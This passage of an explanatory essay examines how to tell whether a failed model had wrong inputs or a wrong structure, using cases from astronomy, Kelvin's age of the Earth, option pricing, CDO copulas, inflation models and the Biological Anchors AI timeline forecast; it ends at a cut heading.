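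Sober doubts that these probabilities have correct values. To calculate how likely Uranus was to follow a particular path if there were seven planets and Newton's theory was false, scientists would have to average over every possible rival theory, including those nobody has thought of, and there is no objective way to weight them. Scientists can use their own degrees of belief instead, but then the result gives nobody else a reason to divide the blame as they do.

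Sober prefers to compare specific alternatives by how probable each makes the observation. In his example, a patient tests positive for tuberculosis on one of two kits. The first kit gives a positive result for 99.7% of people with the disease and 0.2% of people without it. The second does so for 99% and 0.5%. With the first kit, a positive result is about 500 times more likely if the patient has tuberculosis than if not, and with the second, about 200 times. But the result is very weak evidence about which kit the doctor used, because swapping kits changes its probability by at most a factor of 2.5.

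The example refutes the claim, associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, that evidence cannot affect a hypothesis differently from the auxiliary assumptions tested with it. That claim is stronger than Duhem's. The example works because the manufacturers measured the error rates on people whose condition they already knew. Sober accepts that the method can compare only alternatives someone has already thought of, so it could not have led anyone to general relativity.

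### Testing the suspects separately

Mayo's own solution is to investigate each assumption separately. Dorling gave a starting probability of 0.6 to an auxiliary that nobody had tested properly. Mayo argues that in this situation the failed prediction does not discredit the theory, but does not show that the auxiliary is false either. Until scientists have direct evidence that tidal friction was strong enough to explain the failure, they should say that they have not located the fault. Lowering the auxiliary's probability to 0.003 implies that they know much more than that.

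For example, one set of results from the solar eclipse of 1919 disagreed with Einstein's prediction of how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers argued over whether to blame the theory or a distorted mirror. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington blamed the mirror, but he was known to believe in Einstein's theory, which made supporters of Newton more suspicious. The argument that mattered was a detailed analysis of the data, which pointed to the mirror and did not depend on anyone's opinion of Einstein.

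A Bayesian can accept most of this. The searches for Vulcan were separate tests of an auxiliary assumption, and Bayes' rule sensibly describes how much they should have changed people's minds. The remaining disagreement is about what to say before anyone has run such a test. Mayo's caution seems right if the starting probabilities are little more than guesses, though someone who has to act before the tests are finished may need to guess anyway.

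### What else the repair predicts

Scientists can protect almost any theory by changing an auxiliary assumption. The philosopher Imre Lakatos therefore gave credit only to changes that predict something new, and full credit only if observations confirm some of those predictions. He called a series of such changes progressive, and a series that only accounts for known failures degenerating.

The Neptune proposal easily meets this standard, because it explained the motion of Uranus and also predicted where Galle would find the new planet. Gershman (2019) cites it as an ad hoc assumption that led to a discovery, although psychologists often treat such assumptions as a symptom of bad reasoning. The Vulcan proposal also led to new predictions, that observers would see the planet cross the Sun or appear during eclipses, but those predictions failed. The criterion therefore could not have separated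 the two proposals when Le Verrier made them. According to Mayo, Lakatos also conceded that scientists can defend any central theory progressively, so meeting the criterion does not show that the theory is true.

Changes to equations need the same test. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried to explain Mercury by adjusting Newton's law, under which gravity weakens with the square of distance. Hall, in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury*, supposed instead that the force varies as *r*ⁿ, where *r* is the distance and *n* is close to −2. On a nearly circular orbit, the angle between a planet's closest and farthest points from the Sun is then

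θ = 180° / √(3 + n)

If *n* is exactly −2, the angle is 180° and the perihelion stays still. Hall found that −2.00000016 would fit Mercury. That value moves the perihelion by about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the about 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century.

Hall had chosen the exponent to produce that number, so the match was not evidence for it. The same law also has to work for everything else that orbits. Astronomers soon realized, as Sheehan and Misch recount, that it gave unacceptable results for the Moon. It also gives different results from general relativity for the next two planets. The extra motion of the perihelion, in arcseconds per century, would be:

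| Planet | Hall's exponent | General relativity |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43 | 43.0 |
| Venus | 17 | 8.6 |
| Earth | 10 | 3.8 |

Observations have confirmed the relativity figures for all three. Einstein's theory had no free parameter he could adjust to fit Mercury's orbit. His 1915 paper also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by 1.7 arcseconds, twice his earlier figure, and British expeditions reported in 1919 that it did.

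### Kelvin's age of the Earth

Someone can find a real mistake in a model and still be wrong about why the model failed. A well-known example is Lord Kelvin's calculation of the age of the Earth.

Kelvin assumed that the Earth had started out equally hot throughout, that its surface had stayed cool ever since, and that heat moved through the interior only by conduction, as it does through a solid. The cooled outer layer would then thicken with time. Near the surface, the temperature would rise more and more gently with depth, so the steepness of that rise, called the geothermal gradient, could be used to date the Earth. The age is

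age = T² / (πκG²)

where T is the starting temperature relative to the surface, G is the gradient and κ is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly heat spreads through rock.

Kelvin set the temperature at 3,900°C, based on experiments on melting rock, and the gradient at about 36°C per kilometre. With a diffusivity of 38 square kilometres per million years, typical of rock near the surface, the formula gives about 98 million years. Measured gradients varied widely, so he allowed a range of 24 to 400 million years, and later settled on about 20 million. He had also calculated that the Sun could not have shone for more than 100 million years, which must have made the result seem safer. Geologists now put the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years.

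England, Molnar and Richter (2007) argue in *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* that adding heat from radioactivity to Kelvin's model hardly changes his estimate of the Earth's age. The usual explanation for his error, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg repeat, is that he left this heat out.

Radioactive decay produces about half as much heat as the Earth now loses. Most of that heat arises far below the surface, spread through the mantle, the 2,900 km of rock between the crust and the core. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface only from roughly the top 100 km, which is about 5% of the mantle's volume. If the radioactive material were evenly spread, it would supply only about a fortieth of the heat reaching the surface, and including it would raise Kelvin's age by about 5%. England and his co-authors report that a more careful calculation, based on where the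 radioactive material actually is, supports the same conclusion.

Kelvin's error didn't come from his inputs either. With modern values, his method still gives only 24 to 96 million years. Someone could get 4.5 billion years from the formula by making the diffusivity about 46 times smaller, but that would contradict laboratory measurements. Similarly, the 3.3% failure rate contradicted the records in the two-pump example.

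John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the real fault in 1894. After failing to persuade Kelvin privately, he published his objection in *Nature* in 1895. Perry assumed that Kelvin's calculation was correct, so he examined its assumptions. Kelvin had supposed that heat moves equally slowly at every depth. But if the deep interior can flow, hot material rises and cooler material sinks. This process, called convection, carries heat much faster than conduction. In that case, only a thin solid lid at the top cools as Kelvin described. The interior keeps supplying heat to the bottom of the lid, so the temperature gradient near the surface can stay steep for far longer.

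A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. If the interior is perfectly mixed, and the lid and the interior store heat equally well, the time the interior would take to lose its heat at the starting rate is

RL / (3κ)

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,370 km, and L is the thickness of the lid. For a lid 50 km thick, this comes to about 2.8 billion years. Perry's own calculation for a 50 km lid found that the measured gradients were consistent with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. He had not dated the Earth, but he had shown that the gradient could not rule out the ages that geologists wanted.

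| Change to Kelvin's model | Age it allows |
|---|---|
| None | 24 to 400 million years |
| Modern input values | 24 to 96 million years |
| Radioactive heat added | Almost unchanged |
| Convection below a 50 km lid | Up to 2 or 3 billion years |

No single corrected value of the diffusivity could have had the same effect. In Kelvin's formula, a higher diffusivity gives a younger Earth. Perry assumed that heat moved faster only at depth, which allowed the Earth to be much older. He thereby changed the structure of the model, which had assumed the same diffusivity for the lid and the material beneath it.

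Kelvin had evidence against a fluid interior, because studies of the tides showed that at least the outer 1,500 km of the mantle was as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock could be rigid over short periods and still flow over millions of years. He gave the example of cobbler's wax, which Kelvin himself used in a demonstration. Bullets placed on the wax sank through it within a year, and corks placed under it rose to the top. Kelvin did not understand the comparison. Computer models of convection in the mantle have since confirmed Perry's reasoning.

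The radioactivity story probably survived because part of it is true. Kelvin was wrong to assume that there was no undiscovered source of energy. That assumption ruined his estimate for the Sun, which runs on nuclear fusion, but it made little difference to his estimate for the Earth.

Anyone proposing a diagnosis can check for this mistake by rerunning the old model with the correction. This check supported the units error as the cause of the Mars Climate Orbiter's loss, and it ruled out lithium-7 as the main reason for Castle Bravo's unexpected yield. It doesn't require estimating how probable each assumption was. The check can rule out a diagnosis but can't prove one, because a planet of the right mass would also have explained Mercury's orbit.

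A correction that passes therefore needs other evidence, and Perry's already had some. Earlier in the nineteenth century, geologists had worked out that mountains float on denser rock, as icebergs float on water. This requires the mantle to flow, but few people connected it with Perry's correction. England and his co-authors think that if scientists had taken Perry more seriously, they might have accepted continental drift decades earlier.

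## Inputs that need constant readjustment: option prices, mortgage defaults and inflation

Users keep many everyday models working by resetting an input whenever the output drifts from what they observe. A reset is often harmless, but if the model treats a quantity as constant and users have to give it a different value for each case or period, the model's structure is probably wrong. In Scientific American's *Why Economic Models Are Always Wrong*, the financial modeller Paul Wilmott compares this habit to changing the constant in Newton's law of gravity every morning to make it agree with the bathroom scale.

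### One share, several volatilities

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, on a fixed future date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, and Robert Merton developed the same model independently. They assumed that the share price moves at random with a constant volatility, meaning the standard deviation of its yearly returns. They also assumed that traders can buy and sell continuously at no cost. A trader could then reproduce the option's payoff exactly by holding some shares and some borrowed money, and adjusting the amounts as the price moved. The option has to cost the same as this copy, or traders could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the dearer and make a certain profit. The formula is

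C = S N(d₁) − K e^(−rτ) N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)τ] / (σ√τ), d₂ = d₁ − σ√τ

where S is the share price now, K the strike price, τ the time left in years, r the interest rate on a safe loan, σ the volatility, and N(x) the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below x. Traders can look up every input except σ, which concerns the future.

In *All That's Wrong with the Black-Scholes Model*, an issue of his options newsletter, Black (1976) wrote that a market price might differ from the formula's value because the market, the inputs or the formula could be wrong. He expected all three to play a part, and thought the formula's most serious problems came from changes in volatility.

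In Black's example, a share costs $28, the interest rate is zero, and an option allows its holder to buy the share for $40 in six months. The option is worth less than one cent at a volatility of 20% and 46 cents at 40%, about 53 times as much. When the two volatilities are equally likely, he suggested averaging the two option values, which gives about 24 cents.

Suppose that the market prices every option on this share in the same way. A trader who believes in a constant volatility can run the formula backwards to find the σ that produces each price, which is called the implied volatility. The results are:

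| Strike price | Market price | Implied volatility |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $8.20 | 33.5% |
| $28 | $2.36 | 30.0% |
| $40 | $0.24 | 33.8% |

No single volatility fits all three prices, and none of the three figures is the share's real volatility, which is either 20% or 40%. On a graph, the figures form a shallow curve that traders call the volatility smile.

Until 1987, options on the same asset had much the same implied volatility at every strike price. On October 19 of that year, American share prices fell by about a fifth in one day, and implied volatility has varied with the strike price ever since. *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* plots this variation for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in January 1994. Implied volatility was higher for options that pay out after a large fall than for those that pay out after a large rise. These options all depended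 on the same index over the same 47 days, so a change in volatility since the last reading could not explain the difference.

The Black-Scholes formula assumes constant volatility, but records of share returns show more large moves than this allows. That evidence is independent of option prices, which can't refute the assumption alone because implied volatility reflects what traders will pay, and traders may disagree about the true value or pay extra for protection. Weatherall (2017) considers this defence of the formula in *The Peculiar Logic of the Black-Scholes Model*.

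### Why traders kept the formula

Traders know about the smile and still quote option prices as implied volatilities. A three-month option to buy IBM shares at $240 and a six-month option to sell them at $200 are hard to compare by dollar price but can be compared by implied volatility. Two traders can start at 20% and 24%, settle on 22%, and put that number into the formula to get the dollar price. This works even if neither believes the formula, because both use the same one. Weatherall adds that quoting volatilities lets them negotiate without revealing their firms' private models. He also argues that the shape of the smile shows how much more likely traders think large moves are than the formula assumes.

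When the formula is used to quote prices, it is a unit of measurement and its false assumption does little harm, but other uses are riskier. Cifuentes and Charlin (2024) argue in *Further Reflections Based on the Black–Scholes (B-S) Model* that it predicts prices badly but works well in hedging, where traders use it to work out how an option's value responds to small changes in its inputs. But Black had already warned that a seemingly safe hedge can lose money if volatility rises, even if the share price doesn't move.

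### How the Gaussian copula works

Banks later built a similar model for loans. In a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, a bank pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on the repayments in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche, known as equity, takes the first losses. The mezzanine tranches above it lose money only once the equity is gone, and the senior tranches lose money only if a large part of the pool defaults. Buyers need to know how likely the loans are to default together, as well as how likely each one is to default.

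The usual tool was the Gaussian copula, a function based on the bell curve that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace the first version in finance to work by Oldrich Vasicek between 1987 and 1991. David X. Li later extended it to cover when borrowers default as well as whether they do. He borrowed the idea from actuaries, who had used copulas to price annuities for married couples because one spouse's death can raise the other's risk of dying.

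In its simplest form, the calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate each loan's own chance of default, say 2%.
2. Give each borrower a random score from a standard bell curve, representing the value of the borrower's assets. The borrower defaults if the score is below −2.05, which happens 2% of the time.
3. Link the scores by setting each one to √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z. M is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Any two scores then have a correlation of ρ.
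4. Work out how often the scores fall below −2.05 together.

The table gives the results for two loans and for a very large pool. The pool figures come from Vasicek's formula for the chance that no more than a fraction x of the loans default, which is N[(√(1 − ρ) N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √ρ], where p is each loan's chance of default and N⁻¹ is the inverse of N.

| Correlation ρ | Both of two loans default | More than a fifth of the pool defaults |
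|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| 0.3 | 0.17% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.46% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.16% | 3.0% |

Every loan in the table has a 2% chance of default. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly more than doubles the chance that two given loans both default, but it makes heavy losses in the pool nearly 200 times more likely. The value of a senior tranche therefore depends heavily on the correlation, which is very hard to measure.

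The bell curve also makes extreme events nearly independent of each other. With a correlation of 0.3, if one of two loans defaults, the other also defaults 8.3% of the time. For safer loans, each with a 0.1% chance of default, the figure is 1.5%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the loans get safer. This happens at any correlation below 1. With a copula based on the t distribution, a curve with fatter tails, the figure levels off at about 16% for the same correlation and four degrees of freedom (a setting for how fat the tails are). If real borrowers get into trouble together in a severe recession, the Gaussian copula will underestimate the danger to the safest tranches.

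### A separate correlation for each tranche

In 2003 and 2004 banks created standardized tranches that many firms could trade, so modellers could compare the copula with market prices. The correlation describes the pool, so one value should have fitted every tranche, but it never did. The most senior tranches always needed a higher correlation than the mezzanine ones, a pattern traders called the correlation skew. Some mezzanine prices were consistent with two different correlations and others with none.

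In *A device for being able to book P&L*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spears (2014) drew on interviews with 114 people involved in these markets, including 29 quants (financial modellers). They spoke to eight of the quants before the financial crisis, which matters because later interviewees had hindsight and a reason to avoid blame. Five of the eight gave an opinion of the copula, and four of the five were critical. Two of the critics had made important contributions to the model. One quant said it was only an elaborate way of interpolating between known prices.

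The skew could have arisen even if the model was right about defaults. One interviewee explained that the model might give a fair return of 0.03% a year on a very safe tranche, but nobody would read the prospectus and hire a lawyer for less than about 0.1%. On that account, the correlation reflected the buyers' costs, which the model had left out.

The need for readjustment became urgent in May 2005. Hedge funds had been selling insurance on equity tranches and buying it on mezzanine ones, in proportions meant to make gains and losses cancel out if companies in general became safer or riskier. On May 5 the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to "junk" status. Trouble at one or two companies threatens an equity tranche but barely affects a mezzanine one. A large fund apparently began to close its positions, moving prices against other funds with the same trade, which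 then rushed to close theirs. During this "correlation crisis", the skew became so steep that on some days no correlation would reproduce the market's prices. One trader said people knew that the hedge worked only if nothing else changed, and rejected the suggestion that they had trusted their models blindly.

Banks still kept using the copula. Traders wanted the expected profit on a ten-year deal to count towards their bonus for the year they made the deal. Auditors allowed this if the valuation relied on observable numbers and the deal looked properly hedged, and they judged both by the standard model. A trader who used a better model would have seemed to be taking unhedged risks. J.P. Morgan's quants had developed the version that became standard, but the bank did not start valuing its trades with it until a year later, when it did so because everyone else was using it.

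When the model again failed to match prices during the 2007–08 crisis, quants changed another assumption. Instead of assuming that creditors always recover 40% of a defaulted debt, they let the recovery rate fall in bad times. The patched model matched prices on most days.

### What went wrong in 2008

One explanation for the losses on mortgage CDOs is that the inputs came from unusually good years. Securities based on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, dated only from the 1990s, so the rating agencies' default records covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one mild recession. Such a mistake is enough to cause a disaster. In the large pool above, with a correlation of 0.3, if each loan's chance of default is 10% instead of 2%, the chance that more than a fifth of the loans default is 15% instead of 0.7%.

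Salmon (2009), in *The Formula that Killed Wall Street*, blames the correlations, which he says came from the market prices of default insurance during the housing boom. This seems wrong for the ratings that mattered most, because MacKenzie and Spears found that the rating agencies set their correlations for mortgage securities largely by judgement.

Others blame the model's structure. Wilmott told Salmon that no single number can describe how two assets move together. If defaults are weakly related while house prices rise and strongly related when they fall, even a more careful analyst couldn't have found one correlation that fits both periods. INFORMS's *Did Faulty Mathematical Models Cause the Financial Fiasco?* (2009) calls the correlation values "woefully wrong" but describes the copula's lack of any element of time as more worrying. The copula gave banks no way to work out how to hedge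 as conditions changed.

The worst losses came from CDOs whose pools contained mezzanine tranches of other mortgage pools instead of loans. Each tranche spread its risk over many houses, so the bad luck of individual borrowers had mostly averaged out. A tranche would fail mainly if the whole housing market did badly, and then the others would probably fail too. The correlation between tranches should therefore have been far higher than between ordinary loans. In 2001 Standard & Poor's set it at 0.3, the same as for two companies in one industry. This was an incorrect input, since the model had a place for the correlation. But the model's structure hid the reason for the error by treating each tranche as a single company's bond.

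MacKenzie and Spears put more weight on how organizations used the model. At the rating agencies, one team rated the mortgage securities, and another used methods designed for corporate debt to rate the CDOs built from them. Some sellers ran computer searches for the highest-yielding, and in practice riskiest, pool that would still earn a top rating. One firm that managed these CDOs had no correlation model of its own. Citigroup lost $34 billion on mortgage CDOs, and the insurer AIG lost $33 billion. In the derivatives departments that used more sophisticated copulas for corporate debt, losses at a single bank were closer to $1 billion.

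That contrast is good evidence that the equations alone did not cause the disaster, although the comparison isn't clean because mortgages did much worse than corporate debt. Incentives also partly shaped the inputs. Kai Gilkes, who had worked at rating agencies for ten years, told Salmon that if the agencies had allowed for falling house prices, they would never have rated any mortgage CDOs. The agencies could therefore have used better numbers, but they would have lost the business by doing so.

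### When using a model makes it less accurate

The rating agencies assumed that defaults would be rare and only modestly correlated, and sellers exploited that assumption by building products from risky pools that could still get high ratings. This encouraged the risky lending that later led to many defaults at once. MacKenzie and Spears call this counterperformativity, meaning that using a model makes it less accurate.

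The use of Black-Scholes may also have contributed to the 1987 crash. For about a decade before it, traders had made the formula more accurate by buying options that looked cheap by the formula and selling those that looked expensive, which moved prices towards it. But many investors also followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which used the same mathematics and required them to sell shares as prices fell. If enough investors do this, their sales make prices fall further. *From Statistical Physics to Social Sciences* (2023) argues that this feedback considerably amplified the crash, and that Black-Scholes, which does not allow for crashes, therefore helped to cause it. How much it contributed is still uncertain, and MacKenzie and Spears say only that portfolio insurance was involved to some degree. The mechanism is plausible, however. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)*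 (2014) cites a 1998 analysis by Sircar and Papanicolaou, who added the effect of hedging to Black-Scholes and found that hedging increased volatility.

### Inflation and unemployment

The economist Robert Lucas made a more general version of this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). In the 1960s many economists thought that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions. By the mid-1970s both were high. Lucas argued that re-estimating the old relation would not repair it, because it depended on people's expectations, which would change when the government changed its policy.

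In an invented economy, suppose that unemployment, in percent, is

6 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Surprise inflation raises prices before wages catch up, so firms hire more workers. If people have long expected inflation of 2%, an economist who leaves out expectations will find that unemployment equals 7 − ½ × inflation. The government reads this as an offer of 4% unemployment for 6% inflation. It works until people expect 6%, and then unemployment returns to 6%. The economist refits the relation and the government tries again:

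| Inflation people expect | Fitted relation | Inflation tried next | Unemployment promised | Unemployment once people adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 − ½ × inflation | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| 6% | 9 − ½ × inflation | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% | 11 − ½ × inflation | 14% | 4% | 6% |

Each refit matches the recent past but produces the same bad recommendation. The supposed constant rises from 7 to 9 to 11 because it contains expected inflation, which the model has no separate term for. Lucas noted that real forecasters often adjusted their models' constants in this way. These adjustments could keep short-term forecasts accurate, but that accuracy was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy.

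The economist Christopher Sims replied in 1982 that governments rarely adopt a wholly new policy. Most decisions, such as a small change in interest rates, follow a pattern that people already know and allow for, so a refitted model can still be a useful guide to them. The proposed remedy, modelling expectations explicitly, can also make a model less reliable. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer reported in 2003 that some models with explicit expectations were less stable across changes in American monetary policy than models without them. Lucas was right that refitting can fail, but how badly depends on how far a policy departs from what people are used to.

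### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose partners included Merton and Scholes, bet that the prices of similar securities would move closer together. At the start of 1998 it owed about $25 for every dollar of its own. Russia defaulted on part of its debt that August, and the fund lost more than $4 billion within a few months. In September, 14 banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion to prevent a collapse.

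One diagnosis is that the fund underestimated volatilities and correlations because it took them from calm years, though it had allowed for some error. According to MacKenzie's research on the fund, the correlations between its positions had typically been 0.1 or less, and its risk model used 0.3. During the crisis, the correlations rose to about 0.7.

MacKenzie's own explanation is that other traders had copied the fund's positions. When some of them had to sell, prices moved against everyone with the same trades, which forced more sales. Trades in unrelated markets lost money together because the same people held them, much as they did in August 2007, when Goldman Sachs reported its 25-standard-deviation losses. Correcting the correlation in the risk model to 0.7 would have made the fund safer. But past prices gave little reason to choose 0.7, because the number of imitators had grown since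 then. A model that included the imitators would have shown the partners the need to watch how many others held the same positions.

### When readjustment is the right repair

Some quantities do change. The acceleration of a falling object is 9.78 metres per second squared at the equator and 9.83 at the poles. Physicists can measure the local value separately, and the Earth's rotation and shape explain the difference, so using that value doesn't cover up a fault in Newton's theory. Option traders likewise update the interest rate in the Black-Scholes formula. Black listed a constant interest rate among the model's unrealistic assumptions, but it worried him much less than volatility because anyone can observe the rate. Readjustment is more suspicious if the only evidence for the new value is that it makes the model fit.

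A correct model can also need readjustment if there is too little data to determine its inputs. Scientific American describes a test by Jonathan Carter, who studied geophysical models. He invented an oil field that his model described perfectly and used the model to generate three years of data. Then he discarded the original inputs and tried to recover them from the data by standard methods. Many different sets of inputs fitted the three years, and the calibrated model made terrible predictions about what came next. Someone who saw only those predictions might have wrongly blamed the equations.

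Even if the structure is wrong, the diagnostic doesn't identify a better one. Black compared the Black-Scholes formula with an alternative by John Cox and Stephen Ross, in which volatility falls as the share price rises. For a six-month option to buy a $40 share at $57.10, their formula gave about a sixth of the Black-Scholes value. Allowing for general uncertainty about volatility would have raised the value instead.

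A more flexible structure may also fit past prices better and predict worse, which is why statisticians penalize models for extra parameters. In *Implied Volatility Functions*, Dumas, Fleming and Whaley (1996) tested a model that replaced the constant volatility with a function of the asset's price and the date, which could in principle fit all of a day's option prices exactly. On S&P 500 options from 1988 to 1993, the model predicted and hedged worse than a makeshift method that kept Black-Scholes and gave each option its own volatility. Dumas and colleagues softened "worse" to "no better" in the published version. The fitted function changed significantly from week to week, so it needed readjusting just as the constant had. Rosenberg attributes the poor results to this instability.

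## AI timeline forecasts: one wrong number or a wrong method

Forecasts of when AI will match human experts also need frequent revision, and forecasters disagree about whether to correct the inputs or replace the methods. Option traders can compare a formula with market prices every day, but AI forecasters may wait decades to learn whether a forecast was right. In the meantime, they often judge an old forecast by comparing it with newer ones, which could also be wrong.

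### How Biological Anchors worked

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report known as Biological Anchors. Cotra wanted to estimate when developers could first train *transformative AI*, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The median estimate, which has even odds of being too early or too late, fell in the early 2050s. The model has three parts:

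1. **Computation needed.** Training an AI model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23. Cotra made several guesses at how many transformative AI would take, each starting from a biological quantity, and combined them in a weighted average. One guess started from the computing power of the human brain. Another counted the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution.
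2. **Computation affordable.** Developers can use more computation each year because they spend more money and because each operation gets cheaper.
3. **Algorithmic progress.** Better training methods achieve the same result with fewer operations. Multiplying this gain by the growth in real computation gives the growth in *effective computation*.

Transformative AI becomes possible when effective computation reaches the amount needed. In 2020 the gap was about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. If effective computation grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time needed to close the gap is

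years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

Cotra's estimates implied that *g* was about 3.6, which gives nearly 22 years, or a date in the early 2040s. Cotra's forecast was later, in the 2050s, because it assumed that growth in spending would slow, while the formula keeps growth constant. The formula is still useful for seeing which inputs matter most.

### Correcting the growth rate

The blogger Scott Alexander diagnosed the forecast's error in February 2026, in the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He relied on a report card by John Crox, who had compared the model's inputs with 2020 to 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI. Crox was mainly grading Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, but most of the criticisms apply to both versions.

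Effective computation had grown about 10.7-fold a year, not 3.6-fold. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation. They had ignored the growing length of training runs, and they expected algorithmic progress of 30% a year when it was about 200%. In the simple formula, the corrections have these effects:

| Growth in real computation | Algorithmic progress | Effective growth per year | Years to close the gap |
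|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (forecast) | 1.3× (forecast) | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| 3.6× (actual) | 1.3× (forecast) | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| 2.8× (forecast) | 3.0× (actual) | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| 3.6× (actual) | 3.0× (actual) | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes most of the error. Cotra based this estimate mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading image-recognition program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, or about 68% progress a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, partly because nobody could yet measure progress on transformative AI and optimize for it directly.

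The unadjusted 68% figure would have given 18 years, so the adjustment explains less than half of the mistake about algorithms. The rest came from the choice of task. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and AlexNet's task had become easy. Cotra had warned readers that this part of the model had received the least research.

Crox put the corrected figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. Alexander concluded that misjudging one parameter can ruin an otherwise good forecast. But Davidson's model also differed from Cotra's in structure, because it allowed AI to speed up AI research. That change had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043. So about ten of the 23 years between 2053 and 2030 came from the new structure and 13 from new inputs.

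A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* mainly blames the missing equation. Alexander's explanation is better for the period that Crox graded, since AI had barely begun to speed up its own development then, but both changes matter for the date itself.

### Testing which inputs matter

A *sensitivity test* changes one input at a time and measures how much the output changes. In the simple formula, multiplying the required computation by 1,000 delays the date by about five years at Cotra's growth rate and three at the corrected one. Raising algorithmic progress from 30% to 200% makes the date more than eight years earlier. The growth rate mattered more than the biological anchors, which attracted most of the criticism. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain planning hours to days ahead, barely changes the result.

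Some readers had noticed this earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also objected that Cotra had used single values for quantities that were uncertain and would change over time, which made the forecast too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the median forecast in early 2026.

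### The case against the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, thought that better numbers could not fix the model. He didn't believe the anchors were related to how much computation AI would need, because brains and computer programs work so differently. He also expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price, but engineers could by 1920, and extrapolating from the resources available in 1900 would not have predicted that. He also thought the forecast should have been earlier, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would have 30 years to find better ones.

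Critics of Alexander's diagnosis argue that averaging several estimates helps if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not if the estimates have no connection to it. More than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor came from nematodes, which are tiny worms, and the critics saw no reason to think that worm brains show how hard it is to build human-level AI. Alexander argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The critics replied that if a method produces absurd extremes, its middle estimate is suspect too.

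The critics also think the new approach has arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved AI models by letting them do more computation while answering a question (test-time computation). By the critics' estimate, training GPT-5 took less than about ten times as much computation as training GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Cotra's model has no term for this change. Alexander accepts that the change visibly bent the trend, but considers the effect too small to explain the error. Others add that the gain is limited because long answers eventually cost more than paying a person.

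A commenter on Yudkowsky's post defends Biological Anchors as a bad method of predicting timelines, but better than every other. The commenter says that comparing natural and artificial designs worked tolerably in a few cases with known answers, but admits that the evidence is thin and fills only eight pages. Comparing more designs, at several past dates, would test the anchors without waiting for transformative AI.

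### What could separate the two diagnoses

Duhem's problem applies here too, because a failed forecast doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Knowing where the corrected number came from helps somewhat. Epoch AI based the 200% figure on measurements of algorithmic progress in real AI models, whereas an analyst chose the 3.3% pump failure rate to make the model fit. Hobbhahn's criticism also came well before Crox's report card, though Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra did.

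Hindsight still affects the diagnosis. Alexander looked for an error after most forecasters had come to expect earlier dates, and was satisfied when the corrected model gave 2030 because that matched their views. Those views were predictions, not an observed outcome, and later the same year several leading forecasters moved their estimates to 2027, so the corrected model no longer matches them as well.

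"Algorithmic progress" can also cover almost anything. If analysts count every unexpected improvement under that heading, no discovery could count against the method. A fair test would specify in advance which improvements qualify. It would also have to settle whether a single quantity can still represent capability, an idea that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls "increasingly fraught".

The two diagnoses also imply different outcomes. Closing the original gap would bring effective computation to about 10^35 FLOPs, the model's central estimate. Growing 10.7-fold a year, effective computation would reach about 10^31 FLOPs by the end of 2027, or about 10^33 if growth had doubled in late 2025. If AI transforms the world by then, it will have needed a hundred to ten thousand times less computation than the central estimate. That would favour the critics, but it wouldn't settle the question,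 because Cotra's anchors covered a much wider range. If transformative AI instead arrives in the early 2030s, with growth close to the measured rate, that would favour Alexander.

The extent of the harm done by the late date is also uncertain. Yudkowsky believes the date shaped Open Philanthropy's grants. The commenter replied that it made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders and researchers preferred to prepare for early arrival, when they would have more influence over the result.

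### A curve that reaches infinity

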